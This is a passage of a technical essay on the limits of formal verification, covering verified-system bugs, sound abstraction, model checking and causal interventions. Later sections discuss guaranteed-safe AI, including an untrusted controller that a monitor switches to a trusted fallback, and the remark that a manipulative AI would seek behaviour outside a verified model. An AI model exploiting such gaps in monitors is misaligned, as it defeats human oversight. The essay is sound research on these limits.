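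One IronFleet bug violated a more basic assumption, that the verifier has run. The distributed package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The tool managing the prover stopped reading at an earlier message, which reported no errors, and declared the program verified. The tool would have accepted any program, even one that asserted "false".

Yet the proofs seem to have worked well on the parts they covered. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no error in the verified protocols, which are hard to implement. A sample of 555 bug reports from one year for four similar but unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the counts directly, since the verified programs were research prototypes with few users and few features. Still, their explanation for the difference is convincing. A verified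 component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier misses it, while in the shim layer the programmer's mistake alone can cause a failure.

Under the WPA2 Wi-Fi standard, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret session key. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key and starts encrypting, with a counter that must never repeat under the same key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. In the attack Vanhoef described in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* in 2017, an attacker blocks the fourth message, so the device installs the same key again and restarts its counter. The repeated counter values let the attacker decrypt traffic. Versions 2.4 and 2.5 of a common Linux client even installed an all-zero key, apparently because of a remark in the standard about clearing the key from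 memory. Vanhoef estimated that 31.2 per cent of Android devices were at risk from this variant.

Researchers had proved the four-message exchange secure years before the KRACK attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) discusses why this did not rule out the attack. The proofs established that the session key stays private and that the two parties are who they claim to be, and the attack violates neither property. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided the counter does not repeat, but nobody had proved anything about the exchange and the encryption together. In planning terms, resetting the counter is an indirect effect of installing the key. The counter was a variable in the encryption proof, and the installation was a step alongside the exchange proof, so neither model included the dependency between them.

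The official repair did not address every such dependency. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, made devices reinstall a group key by combining ordinary key messages with those for a power-saving sleep mode. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation is harder than expected and called for a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard itself.

More recent cases come from cryptographic libraries advertised as verified. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi calls the line between proved code and merely trusted code the verification boundary, and argues that users get false assurance if developers do not say clearly where it is. *Cryspen Series* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software,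 also reports errors in the formal specifications, unproven axioms, and a build system that did not check the proofs by default. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi criticizes the program that translates Rust code into the prover's language, because the proof is then about a translation that may differ from the original.

Kobeissi's firm is a critic with findings to promote, and the count of 13 does not by itself show that verification is worse than the alternative. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, mentions several bugs in HACL\* over nine years of use. HACL\* is an older verified library with 135,000 lines of generated C, and even it depends on about 1,800 lines of C that do not come from the verified source.

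### A checklist for an auditor

The auditor must find the premises that the certificate omits and decide who can vouch for each. They can work through much of the list below without knowing logic, but someone has to print the model in a readable form.

1. **Print the causes of every fluent.** For each fluent in the specification, list the actions and rules that can change it, and turn the list into a sentence that begins with "only" or "nothing". If a bad outcome has no listed cause, reject the proof.
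2. **Mark the lines that rest on inertia.** Start with those that the conclusion depends on, such as line 7 above. Ask someone who knows the place what else could change each of these facts during the plan.
3. **Change something that ought to matter.** Move the plant on or off duct 1 and run the verifier again. If the verdict stays the same, the specification may have no connection to the ducts. Fonseca and colleagues did the equivalent for IronFleet, with a program that randomly disabled parts of the code and looked for versions that still passed.
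4. **Follow the effects out of the model.** For each direct effect, ask what it changes that has no fluent, then what that changes in turn. Stop when the trail ends or leads back to a fluent in the model. The pressure in the pipes turns up at this point.
5. **List everyone and everything else that acts.** Include visitors, timers, automatic controls and other robots. Either their actions belong in the model, or somebody must keep them away while the plan runs.
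6. **Date the initial state.** Record who observed each starting fact and when. If nobody observed it, check the plan with the fact true and with it false. Compare the list of objects with the real room in the same way.
7. **Compare the premises about equipment with its documentation, then test them.** *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* shows the value of this. The 2026 paper reports that a model checker predicted that a payment program could mark an order as paid after a card provider had approved only part of the amount. The provider's documentation confirmed that partial approval is a real option which merchants can switch on. In test runs the unmodified program then recorded charges of $16.80 against orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid.
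8. **Give the verifier something false to prove.** Do this on the machine and with the settings that produced the certificate. It would have exposed the IronFleet bug immediately. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts that random test programs revealed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, so the verifier itself deserves some suspicion.
9. **Find a reviewer who did not write the model.** In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), where AI agents built verified checkers, independent reviewers with concrete counterexamples found errors in specifications that the agents' own tests had missed. The paper accepts that one cannot prove a specification adequate.
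10. **Review every change to the premises as strictly as a change to the code.** *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that an organisation whose proof fails just before a release may weaken the specification until it passes, and that this is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement. A new entry in an `UNCHANGED` list, or a shorter list of causes, can have the same result. After any such change the old certificate is void and the verifier has to run again.

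## Leaving variables out without making the proof unsound

Auditing a model tends to add variables to it. Tracing the effects of put2, for example, turns up the pressure in the pipes, the shutter and the television's temperature. Each true-or-false fluent doubles the number of combinations a verifier may have to consider, so thirty fluents give about a billion. A modeller therefore has to leave some variables out, and how they do it determines whether the proof remains sound.

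Suppose the modeller removes *blocked1* and keeps *blocked2* and *stuffy*. In the full model, put2 makes the room stuffy if duct 1 is blocked, and the small model can no longer express that condition. The modeller can write a variable-dropping abstraction, as if duct 1 did not exist. Put2 then blocks duct 2 and, by inertia, leaves the air alone. Or they can write a sound abstraction, which admits that the air may go either way. In TLA+ the two versions differ in one line:

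```
\* sound abstraction
Put2 == /\ ~blocked2
        /\ blocked2' = TRUE
        /\ stuffy' \in BOOLEAN

\* variable-dropping abstraction
Put2 == /\ ~blocked2
        /\ blocked2' = TRUE
        /\ UNCHANGED stuffy
```

The line with `BOOLEAN` lets the new value of *stuffy* be true or false. The other actions change too:

| Action | Full model | Sound small model | Variable-dropping small model |
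|---|---|---|---|
| put2 | stuffy if duct 1 is blocked | stuffy or fresh | air unchanged |
| take2 | fresh | fresh | air unchanged |
| put1 | stuffy if duct 2 is blocked | stuffy if duct 2 is blocked | action missing |
| take1 | fresh | fresh | action missing |

The sound model keeps put1 and take1 even though duct 1 has gone, because both can change the air.

The two models lead to different verdicts on a plan to put the television on duct 2 when the air starts fresh. In the sound model the room may end up stuffy, so the verifier rejects the plan. In the variable-dropping model the air stays fresh, so the verifier accepts it. If the plant is on duct 1, the acceptance is a false certificate. If duct 1 is clear, the sound model leads the verifier to reject a safe plan because it doesn't record where the plant is.

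### What the small model has to cover

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, gave a definition that makes "sound" precise. Describe the detailed system by a set S of states, a set I of initial states and a set R of transitions, which are pairs (s, s′) such that the system can go from s to s′ in one step. Let h map each detailed state to its counterpart in the small model. For the ducts, h erases the value of *blocked1*, so the state with a plant on duct 1 and the state without one share a counterpart as long as the rest is the same. Write Î and R̂ for the initial states and transitions of the small model. It is a sound abstraction if

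1. whenever s ∈ I, h(s) ∈ Î, and
2. whenever (s, s′) ∈ R, (h(s), h(s′)) ∈ R̂.

Every real starting point and every real step has a counterpart in the model. Checking a particular plan requires showing that condition 2 holds for each action separately.

With the plant on duct 1, put2 leads from {blocked1, ¬blocked2, ¬stuffy} to {blocked1, blocked2, stuffy}. Erasing *blocked1* gives a step from {¬blocked2, ¬stuffy} to {blocked2, stuffy}. The sound model has this step, but the variable-dropping model lacks it and so fails condition 2. The conditions allow extra steps, but for a given h the most accurate small model has only the steps they require.

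Dalrymple and colleagues use the same idea when they ask for world models that are sound abstractions of physics. Their formula is f∘a ⪯ a∘g, read from left to right. Here f is a step of the real system, g is a step of the small model, and a links each real state to its abstract counterparts. If we ignore probabilities and give every state one counterpart, the formula becomes

h(Next(s)) ⊆ Next̂(h(s))

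where Next(s) is the set of states that can follow s. This is condition 2 again. Taking a real step and then erasing the detail must never lead anywhere that the small model could not reach by erasing the detail first. Their version is more general because f and g return probability distributions and a real state may have several counterparts.

### Why invariants carry over

If a verifier proves that "the room is not stuffy" is true in every state the small model can reach, then it is also true in every state the real system can reach. This follows because, by induction on the number of steps, if the real system can reach s, the small model can reach h(s).

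- **No steps.** If s is an initial state, h(s) is one too, by condition 1.
- **One more step.** Suppose the real system reaches s in n steps and then moves to s′. By the induction hypothesis the small model can reach h(s). By condition 2 it has a step from h(s) to h(s′), so it can reach h(s′).

For every reachable state s, the small model can reach h(s). None of the small model's reachable states is stuffy, so h(s) is not stuffy. Since h does not change the value of *stuffy*, s is not stuffy either. This last step requires that h never merge a safe state with an unsafe one. If h erased *stuffy* as well, the specification could not be stated in the small model.

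Clarke and colleagues prove a much more general theorem. It covers every statement about all possible paths that can be written in a large temporal logic, such as "whenever the robot blocks a duct, it eventually clears it". If such a statement is true in the small model, its translation is true of the detailed system. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes this weak preservation from strong preservation, where false statements carry over as well. Clarke and colleagues found that requiring strong preservation generally allows very little simplification.

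Under weak preservation, a failure in the small model does not show that the full model fails, because the bad run may use one of the extra steps. A statement that some path exists, such as "the robot can put the television on duct 2", can also be true in the small model and false in the full one. If the modeller erased *blocked2* as well, put2 would seem possible even with something already on the duct. A safety proof in a sound abstraction therefore needs a separate proof that the robot can carry out each action. The abstraction can also hide deadlock, where a system gets stuck, so the 1994 paper recommends proving the stronger property that the system always makes progress.

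Abstraction can make much larger systems checkable. Clarke and colleagues used it to verify a processor circuit with over 4,000 state variables and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. They also verified a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which was infeasible to check directly. Instead of erasing variables, they coarsened them, keeping only the remainders of one factor and of the running total after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 or 32. These five remainders determine any number below 110,880, the product of the five divisors, and a 16-bit result is always below 65,536. Five easy checks, one per divisor, therefore proved the answer correct, in under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time. A multiplier that always reported an overflow would also have met the specification, so they ruled that out with a second abstraction that kept only the rough size of each number.

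### Planners and verifiers need different things from a small model

Planning researchers have left out detail since the 1970s for a different purpose, which is to find plans faster. Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974), a successor to STRIPS, ranked preconditions by how critical they were and first looked for a plan that satisfied only the most critical ones. It could plan a robot's route through the rooms while ignoring whether the doors were open, then add the steps for opening them. In the early 1990s Craig Knoblock's ALPINE found such hierarchies automatically. It removed whole fluents, in an order chosen so that restoring the detail would not undo what the abstract plan had achieved. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang studied when such hierarchies speed up planning. In the ideal case, which they named the downward refinement property, the planner can fill in the details of any abstract plan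 without abandoning it.

A planner can safely use a small model that is misleading because it still has the full one. If the abstract plan requires opening a door that nobody can open, the planner finds the problem while adding detail and tries another plan, so the error only wastes time. A verifier has no later stage that would catch the error.

A planner and a verifier can draw opposite conclusions from the same small model, such as a pattern projection. To build one, the planner chooses a few fluents, called a pattern, and erases all the others from the states, preconditions, effects and goal. It then computes the length of the shortest plan in the projection. Any real plan is still a plan after the erasure, so this length is a lower bound on the length of the shortest real plan, and the planner can use it to guide its search.

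Suppose the modeller has split put2 in the style of STRIPS, into one action for when duct 1 is clear and another for when it is blocked. Erasing *blocked1* removes the precondition that distinguished them, so in the projection both actions are possible whenever duct 2 is clear. Both block duct 2, but one leaves the air fresh and the other makes the room stuffy. The projection is a sound abstraction because the two actions cover both real outcomes. But a planner may choose its actions, so it will choose the harmless one and report a plan that keeps the room fresh. In the real room, the outcome depends on whether duct 1 is blocked, so a verifier has to consider both actions.

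A planner needs one run that ends well, while a verifier needs every run to be acceptable. Over-approximation adds runs, so the planner may return a plan that fails in the full model, and the verifier may reject a plan that is safe. But if no plan in the projection makes the room stuffy, no plan in the full model does either, so the projection is enough to prove that no plan exists.

This behaviour depends on the split. If put2 instead has a conditional effect, `(when (blocked1) (stuffy))`, then put2 always makes the room stuffy if we erase *blocked1* from the condition, and never does if we erase the whole clause. Neither version covers both outcomes, and erasing the clause gives exactly the variable-dropping model.

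### Restoring only the variables that matter

A verifier that rejects a plan in a sound abstraction returns a counterexample, a run of the small model that violates the specification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, use it to decide which detail to restore:

1. Build a coarse abstraction from the text of the program.
2. Check the specification in it. If it is true there, it is true of the detailed system, and the procedure stops.
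3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the detailed model. If it works there, report a real error.
4. If it does not, the counterexample is spurious. Find where the replay breaks down, split the abstract state at that point into finer ones, and return to step 2.

For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract model can stay in "go" forever, which is a spurious counterexample to the true claim that the light always turns red again.

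In the television example, the counterexample is that put2 makes the room stuffy. If duct 1 is clear in the full model, the replay leaves the air fresh, so the counterexample is spurious. The abstract state "duct 2 clear, air fresh" covers both a room with a plant on duct 1 and a room without one. Splitting that state into these two cases lets the verifier accept the plan. If the full model has a plant on duct 1, the replay makes the room stuffy, so the plan is unsafe.

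Finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so the program uses a reasonably good one. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, it abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error. Two other versions of the underlying checking tool could not handle the design.

An earlier method, Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, works on whole variables. It starts with the parts of the system closest to the specification and lets every other variable take any value at every step. If a counterexample is spurious, it restores some of those variables. All these procedures look for missing detail in an existing, larger model, so they can restore *blocked1* but cannot discover a shutter that the larger model never included.

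### Small models with actions of their own

A modeller may also want to merge several actions into one. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, an extended version of their 2017 work, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) connect two theories in the situation calculus by a refinement mapping. The mapping assigns a program of low-level actions to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fluent. In their example, a company has to get a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level action "deliver" stands for unloading the shipment and getting a signature, and the fluent "delivered" means unloaded and signed for. A high-level route stands for two roads, and the fluent "priority" means that the shipment is express or the weather is bad.

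Their definition of a sound abstraction requires more than over-approximation. For every world the low-level theory permits, the high-level theory must permit a matching one, and each must be able to imitate what the other does. So if the high-level theory implies that a plan works, the low-level theory implies that there is a way to carry it out. This closes the gap about possible actions. In a complete abstraction, every world the high-level theory permits also has a low-level counterpart. The delivery example is not complete. The low-level theory includes the fact that the shipment is express, which rules out the route that priority shipments must avoid. The high-level theory leaves open whether the shipment has priority, so it still allows that route.

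Merging actions can hide unsafe situations from a safety proof, because the high-level theory describes only the situations before and after each high-level action. Suppose that "exchange the plant for the television" stands for putting the television on duct 2 and then taking the plant off duct 1. The room is fresh before and after the exchange but stuffy between the two steps. A high-level proof that the room is never stuffy would be correct about the high-level situations but would not cover the stuffy one between them. Either the specification has to cover the intermediate situations, or the modeller has to show separately that the program each high-level action stands for passes through them safely.

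Banihashemi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for an abstraction to be sound or complete, but someone still has to write the high-level theory. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute a high-level theory from the low-level theory and the mapping. The method works for a restricted class of programs and mappings, and Fang, Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier method that did this.

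### Proofs that reject everything, and models nobody can check

A sound abstraction is trivial to write. A model in which any state can follow any other satisfies both conditions for every system, but it is useless because no plan is safe in it. Over-approximation becomes vacuous gradually. Freeing one variable rules out a few good plans, and freeing twenty may make the verifier reject every plan that does anything.

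Part of the problem is that the small model doesn't track the values of the variables it leaves out. Suppose the robot puts the television on duct 2, takes it off and puts it back. If nobody else touches anything, the air goes stale both times or neither time. The sound small model also allows the air to stay fresh the first time and go stale the second. The number of such impossible runs grows with the length of the plan.

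Probabilities can keep the small model from rejecting the plan outright. In the formal appendix of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action. Suppose people who checked the room found something on duct 1 in at most 2 per cent of cases. The small model could then allow any probability of stuffiness between 0 and 0.02, and the plan would pass a specification that tolerates a probability of 0.05. But the proof would depend on the 2 per cent figure being correct.

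Over-approximation is useful when knowledge is incomplete. If the modeller lets *blocked1* take any value at any time, the proof covers everything that acts through duct 1, even causes that nobody has thought of, along with known ones such as a plant, a visitor's suitcase or the automatic shutter. The proof does not cover a burning candle, which spoils the air without touching the ducts, if the model still derives *stuffy* from the ducts alone.

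We can prove both conditions for a computer program. Clarke and colleagues' 1994 method derives the small model directly from the program's text, and a theorem shows that the model loses none of the program's behaviours. A room has no such text, so condition 2 is an empirical claim about every step the room could ever take. No number of observations can prove it, though a single contrary observation refutes it. The theorem that invariants carry over is proved mathematically, but it depends on this empirical claim.

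In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) considers agents that learn their world models from data, and describes the abstraction as a contract between the learned model and the real environment that must be rechecked as the agent's behaviour changes. In the paper's example, a delivery robot learns its way around a warehouse mostly in the main corridor. It then finds a shortcut that the model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and the robot has hardly any data from there. Existing estimates of a model's error often assume that the data keep coming from the same places, which is no longer true when the agent switches to a better route. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat such a route as uncertified until the agent has collected enough data, but the paper reports no experiments.

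### Can anyone over-approximate the world?

People disagree about whether this could work for powerful AI systems. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI point out that the best existing examples prove much less. Engineers formally verified that software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal errors, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

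The critics also argue that the most serious threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model accurately. One proposed application is a machine that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. They say that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole body for years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. They add that nobody could collect the data needed to start such a simulation. In its strongest form, the criticism is that over-approximations exist but none are useful. For example, what would a sound over-approximation of human psychology look like if the specification is that an AI system must not manipulate people?

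The defenders answer that a sound model does not have to be precise. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they suggest, it is enough to check each protein it codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells and find that no pair could let the virus in. They accept that such a conservative test would also block some useful gene therapies.

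This reply removes the need for a whole-body simulation, but its small model covers only one route to harm. A DNA sequence might also code for a toxin, or somebody might insert it into human cells with a gene-editing tool. The model leaves out both possibilities, so it would be unsound as a model of harm in general. A more modest proposal seems stronger to me as an engineering claim. A board of biosafety experts approves a list of permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing else. The proof is then about a machine that engineers designed, and the board makes the judgement about human biology.

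People are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to check them all. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, no chatbot would pass. If the set is narrower, the proof relies on an empirical claim about psychology, and a manipulative system would look for ways to cause behaviour outside the set. Defenders of the method largely concede this. They do not propose it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommend it for domains with a solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

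They also propose guaranteeing less at a time. A powerful but untrusted controller runs the system, and a simple, trusted one stands by. Before each step, the verifier proves only that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, which means looking about two steps ahead. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and switches to the trusted controller if the two don't match. The guarantee holds only if the small model covers every real step, and the monitor tests that condition, which answers one critic's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the monitor detects a missing step only after it has happened. That is good enough for stale air, since the robot can lift the television off again, but not for an explosion, which can't be undone.

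The critics' remaining complaint is that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in the open world to show that it is important. This objection seems fair. The defenders' best answer is that securing the closed domains, above all software, would remove many of the means by which a hostile person or AI system could do damage. That is a good reason to do the work, though the benefit is smaller than a guarantee about the AI system's effects on the world would be.

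### ARIA moves towards software

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has also moved in this direction, shifting towards formal tooling and cybersecurity. In the original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple that ARIA published in November 2025, explains the change. ARIA had been about to select a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. It stopped the selection after Dalrymple came to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the required abilities.

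The agency instead widened its toolkit beyond controlling physical systems, to verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use these connections in place of dedicated wires.

In its current thesis, which Nora Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, ARIA gives up its original hope of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which it now considers less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient. It chose cybersecurity partly because of HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew on board. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the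 tools improve.

Starting with software makes sense given the two conditions. A tool can derive a sound abstraction from a program's text, so the empirical premise only has to cover the hardware, the users and the attackers. That premise can still fail, as the failures of verified systems show. The thesis predicts that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Its funding therefore goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and to monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs.

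ARIA suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, where the causes are uncertain. This is a weaker goal than a safety proof needs, because a consistent model can still lack a stuffiness rule.

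## Treating an action as an intervention in a causal model

Modellers can't derive a ventilation fan's effect on a crowded room from a program's text, so they usually estimate it from the building's records. But people, not the planner, were setting the fan when those records were made, so the estimated frequencies can be accurate for the records and still wrong for the system that the proof is about. Researchers who estimate effects from data formally treat an action as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

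### Replacing one mechanism

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable it explains. Everything else enters through background variables, whose values come from outside the model. For the ducts:

```
blocked1 = u1
blocked2 = u2
stuffy   = blocked1 ∧ blocked2
```

Here u1 and u2 stand for whatever normally determines whether something is on each duct. The right-hand side of each equation determines the left, not the other way round. To apply the intervention do(blocked2 = true), we replace the equation for *blocked2* with "blocked2 = true" and solve the system again. The room is then stuffy exactly when duct 1 is blocked. The plant stays where it is because the intervention doesn't change the equation for *blocked1*.

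In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which dates from 1994, Pearl (2013) argues that treating an action as an intervention handles the frame problem, the ramification problem and simultaneous actions together. In Pearl's view, the world consists of a few basic mechanisms, each involving few variables. An elementary action overrules one mechanism and leaves the others alone, so the modeller only has to identify that mechanism. Solving the remaining equations gives the indirect effects. An intervention on a variable can change only its descendants, the variables reached by following arrows from cause to effect, so everything else keeps its distribution. Two simultaneous actions are modelled by replacing two equations.

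The same idea works with probabilities. Without intervention, the probability of a complete state is a product with one factor per variable, P(xᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ are the values of the direct causes of Xᵢ. Setting Xᵢ removes its factor and leaves the rest unchanged. This differs from ordinary conditioning. In Pearl's example, observing a low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but forcing the needle down is not.

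In a 1999 paper, Pearl explains why descriptions of actions can be so short. Tipping the first domino in a row eventually moves them all, yet it overrides only the mechanism that keeps the first one upright. The model also covers actions that nobody listed. In the duct model, one can leave each of the three variables alone, set it to true or set it to false, which gives 27 combinations. With 30 variables, there are about 200 trillion.

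These equations describe a single moment, so they contain no inertia. If somebody saw the plant on duct 1 a minute ago, the equations alone do not imply that it is still there. Pearl carries the information over in the background variables. One infers from the observation that u1 is true, replaces the equation for *blocked2*, and solves. This assumes that u1 has not changed since the observation, which is false if a visitor has moved the plant. Pearl illustrates the assumption with a bet on a coin. Someone who bet heads and won can correctly say that a bet on tails would have lost, but cannot conclude that tails will lose next time, because the next toss is a new one. Goldszmidt and Darwiche's *Action Networks* extends causal networks with time, persistence and preconditions, which a planner needs.

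### How interventions differ from causal rules

The rules of McCain and Turner have the same direction as the stuffiness equation, and under both methods the television makes the room stuffy if the plant is on duct 1. The methods give different results when an action sets a variable whose causes are still active. If both ducts are blocked and an action has the direct effect "not stuffy", the rules make the action impossible, because the blocked ducts still cause stuffiness, which contradicts the effect. The intervention do(stuffy = false) deletes the stuffiness equation, so the air becomes fresh while both ducts stay blocked.

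An intervention that sets *stuffy* directly describes opening a window well, because the window brings in air by another route. If the robot only waves a newspaper about, the causal rules linking the ducts to *stuffy* are a better description. A verifier that lets a plan set *stuffy* directly therefore needs evidence that the robot has an action that overrides the effect of the ducts.

The person who writes a causal rule also has to supply its direction. In 1953, Herbert Simon described a procedure that can sometimes recover the direction from constraints that have none. As Pearl explains it, the procedure tries to match each constraint with a variable that it determines. If only one matching is possible, it fixes the direction of every arrow. In the duct room, u1 determines *blocked1* and u2 determines *blocked2*, so *stuffy* is the only variable left for the constraint stuffy ↔ (blocked1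 ∧ blocked2) to determine. The constraint alone left open whether the room would become stuffy or a plant would move because the other mechanisms were missing.

Simon's procedure does not order the variables when several equations must be solved together, as with prices and demand. Some systems also have no natural matching between variables and mechanisms. In a network of resistors, "increase this current" does not specify an action, because there are many ways to do it, each with different side effects.

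### A common cause missing from the data

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of two modelled variables is in the model. It means that the background variables of different equations are independent of one another. If the assumption is false, two variables can rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

Suppose a building's staff can run a fan slowly or fast, and the air is sometimes bad. The room is crowded half the time. Staff run the fan slowly in 20 per cent of crowded hours and 80 per cent of empty ones. With a slow fan, the air is bad in 50 per cent of crowded hours and 5 per cent of empty ones. The log contains the fan speed and the air quality, but not the number of people. Over 1,000 hours:

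| | Crowded | Empty | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in which staff run the fan slowly | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Bad air in those hours | 50 | 20 | 70 (14%) |
| Hours if a controller always runs it slowly | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Bad air in those hours | 250 | 25 | 275 (27.5%) |

The safety specification allows bad air in at most 20 per cent of hours. In the log, the air was bad in 14 per cent of the hours when the fan ran slowly. A modeller puts this figure in the model, and the verifier certifies a controller that always runs the fan slowly to save energy. In use, the air is bad in 27.5 per cent of hours. The log is accurate and the proof has no errors, but the modeller used P(bad | slow) where the model needed P(bad | do(slow)). The 14 per cent was low because the staff avoided running the fan slowly in the dangerous hours, which the controller does not do.

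A longer log would only confirm the 14 per cent. A model with just the two variables can reproduce every frequency in the log, so a good fit is no evidence of causal sufficiency. Some other kinds of information do help:

- **Recording the crowd.** Among hours that are equally crowded, it makes no difference whether staff or the controller chose the speed. The modeller can therefore average the two rates using how often each kind of hour occurs: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275.
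- **Setting the fan at random for a trial period.** A coin toss does not depend on the crowd, so the frequencies in the trial are the effects of the fan. The drawback is that people have to breathe the air during the trial.
- **Measuring the airflow.** Suppose the fan affects the air only through the airflow, the crowd does not affect the airflow, and the airflow varies somewhat at each fan speed, for example because filters clog at random. Then the log is enough without a head count.

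The last result follows from three rules in Pearl's 1994 paper for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed frequencies. Writing z for the airflow and x for the speed that staff chose, one gets

P(bad | do(slow)) = Σ_z P(z | slow) × Σ_x P(bad | z, x) P(x)

The modeller works out how often a slow fan produces each level of airflow, then how each level affects the air, averaged over the staff's usual choices. Because one measurement is missing, the formula relies on three assumptions about ventilation that an engineer can check.

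### Bounds that need no such assumption

Without any of this, the log still limits what the answer can be. Staff ran the fan slowly in half of all hours, and the air was bad in 7 per cent of all hours while they did. In the other half, nobody saw what a slow fan would have done. It might have left bad air in none of those hours or in all of them:

P(bad, slow) ≤ P(bad | do(slow)) ≤ P(bad, slow) + P(fast)

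0.07 ≤ P(bad | do(slow)) ≤ 0.57

The true value, 0.275, lies inside this range. A verifier that requires the controller to meet the specification for every value in the range uses 0.57 and rejects the controller.

The range does for probabilities what a sound abstraction does by letting *stuffy* take either value, and the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues can express it. The range is just as cautious, since the verifier would reject the controller even under a 50 per cent limit, which the controller would easily meet. Engineering knowledge can narrow the range. If tests show that even a packed room has bad air at most half the time with a slow fan, the upper bound falls to 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.32, which is enough to certify a limit of 35 per cent but not one of 20 per cent.

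The bounds also assume that future hours resemble those in the log. If the owner turns the room into a theatre that is full every evening, the rate with a slow fan is 50 per cent, and in a hotter or more crowded room it could be higher than 57 per cent.

### Which variables can stay out

A causal model doesn't need to include every variable that influences the air. In the earlier shutter example, blocking duct 2 raises the pressure in the pipes, and the pressure closes a shutter on duct 1. The modeller can omit the pressure by substituting its equation into the next one, which gives a direct arrow from *blocked2* to *blocked1*. Removing the pressure without preserving that influence would make the model unsound.

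A procedure called latent projection does this for any causal diagram. For each pair of variables A and B that remain:

1. Draw an arrow from A to B if one can follow arrows from A to B passing only through omitted variables.
2. Draw a two-headed arrow between A and B if an omitted variable leads to both of them through omitted variables only.

In the fan example, leaving the crowd out of the model puts a two-headed arrow between the fan speed and the air. The arrow marks where causal sufficiency fails, and a verifier that accounts for it will use the bounds instead of the 14 per cent.

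Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, prove that dropping a variable leaves the predictions for the rest unchanged if the variable has no effects within the model or if nobody intervenes on it. The condition about interventions matters for the pressure because a plumber might open a relief valve. The shutter would then stay open even with duct 2 blocked, and a model without the pressure cannot represent the plumber's action. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) extends such results to models with loops, where two variables can sometimes be removed together even though one of them cannot be removed alone.

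| Omitted variable | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | pressure in the pipes | harmless if the arrow stays and no action sets the variable |
| Cause of one variable only | a fan switch that sticks at random | becomes part of that variable's background variation |
| Common cause of two variables | the crowd | frequencies in the log are no longer effects |
| Effect of modelled variables only | mould behind the wall | predictions stay correct, but the model does not cover the harm |

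The mould poses a different problem from the crowd. Suppose a slow fan leaves the building damp and mould grows inside a wall. The mould does not influence the fan, the crowd or, for now, the air, so causal sufficiency holds. By Rubenstein and colleagues' result, a model that omits the mould still predicts all the other variables exactly. Measuring the fan, crowd and air therefore could not reveal the omission, even in a perfectly randomised trial.

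An auditor checking causal sufficiency works backwards from the modelled variables to their causes, and can do this without error and still miss the mould. Somebody has to trace each action's effects forwards, as in the auditor's checklist, to find the mould and then add it to the specification.

An omitted effect can also distort the estimates if it determines which records exist. If staff logged air quality only in hours when somebody complained, the log would overrepresent hours with bad air.

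### Actions that change several variables at once

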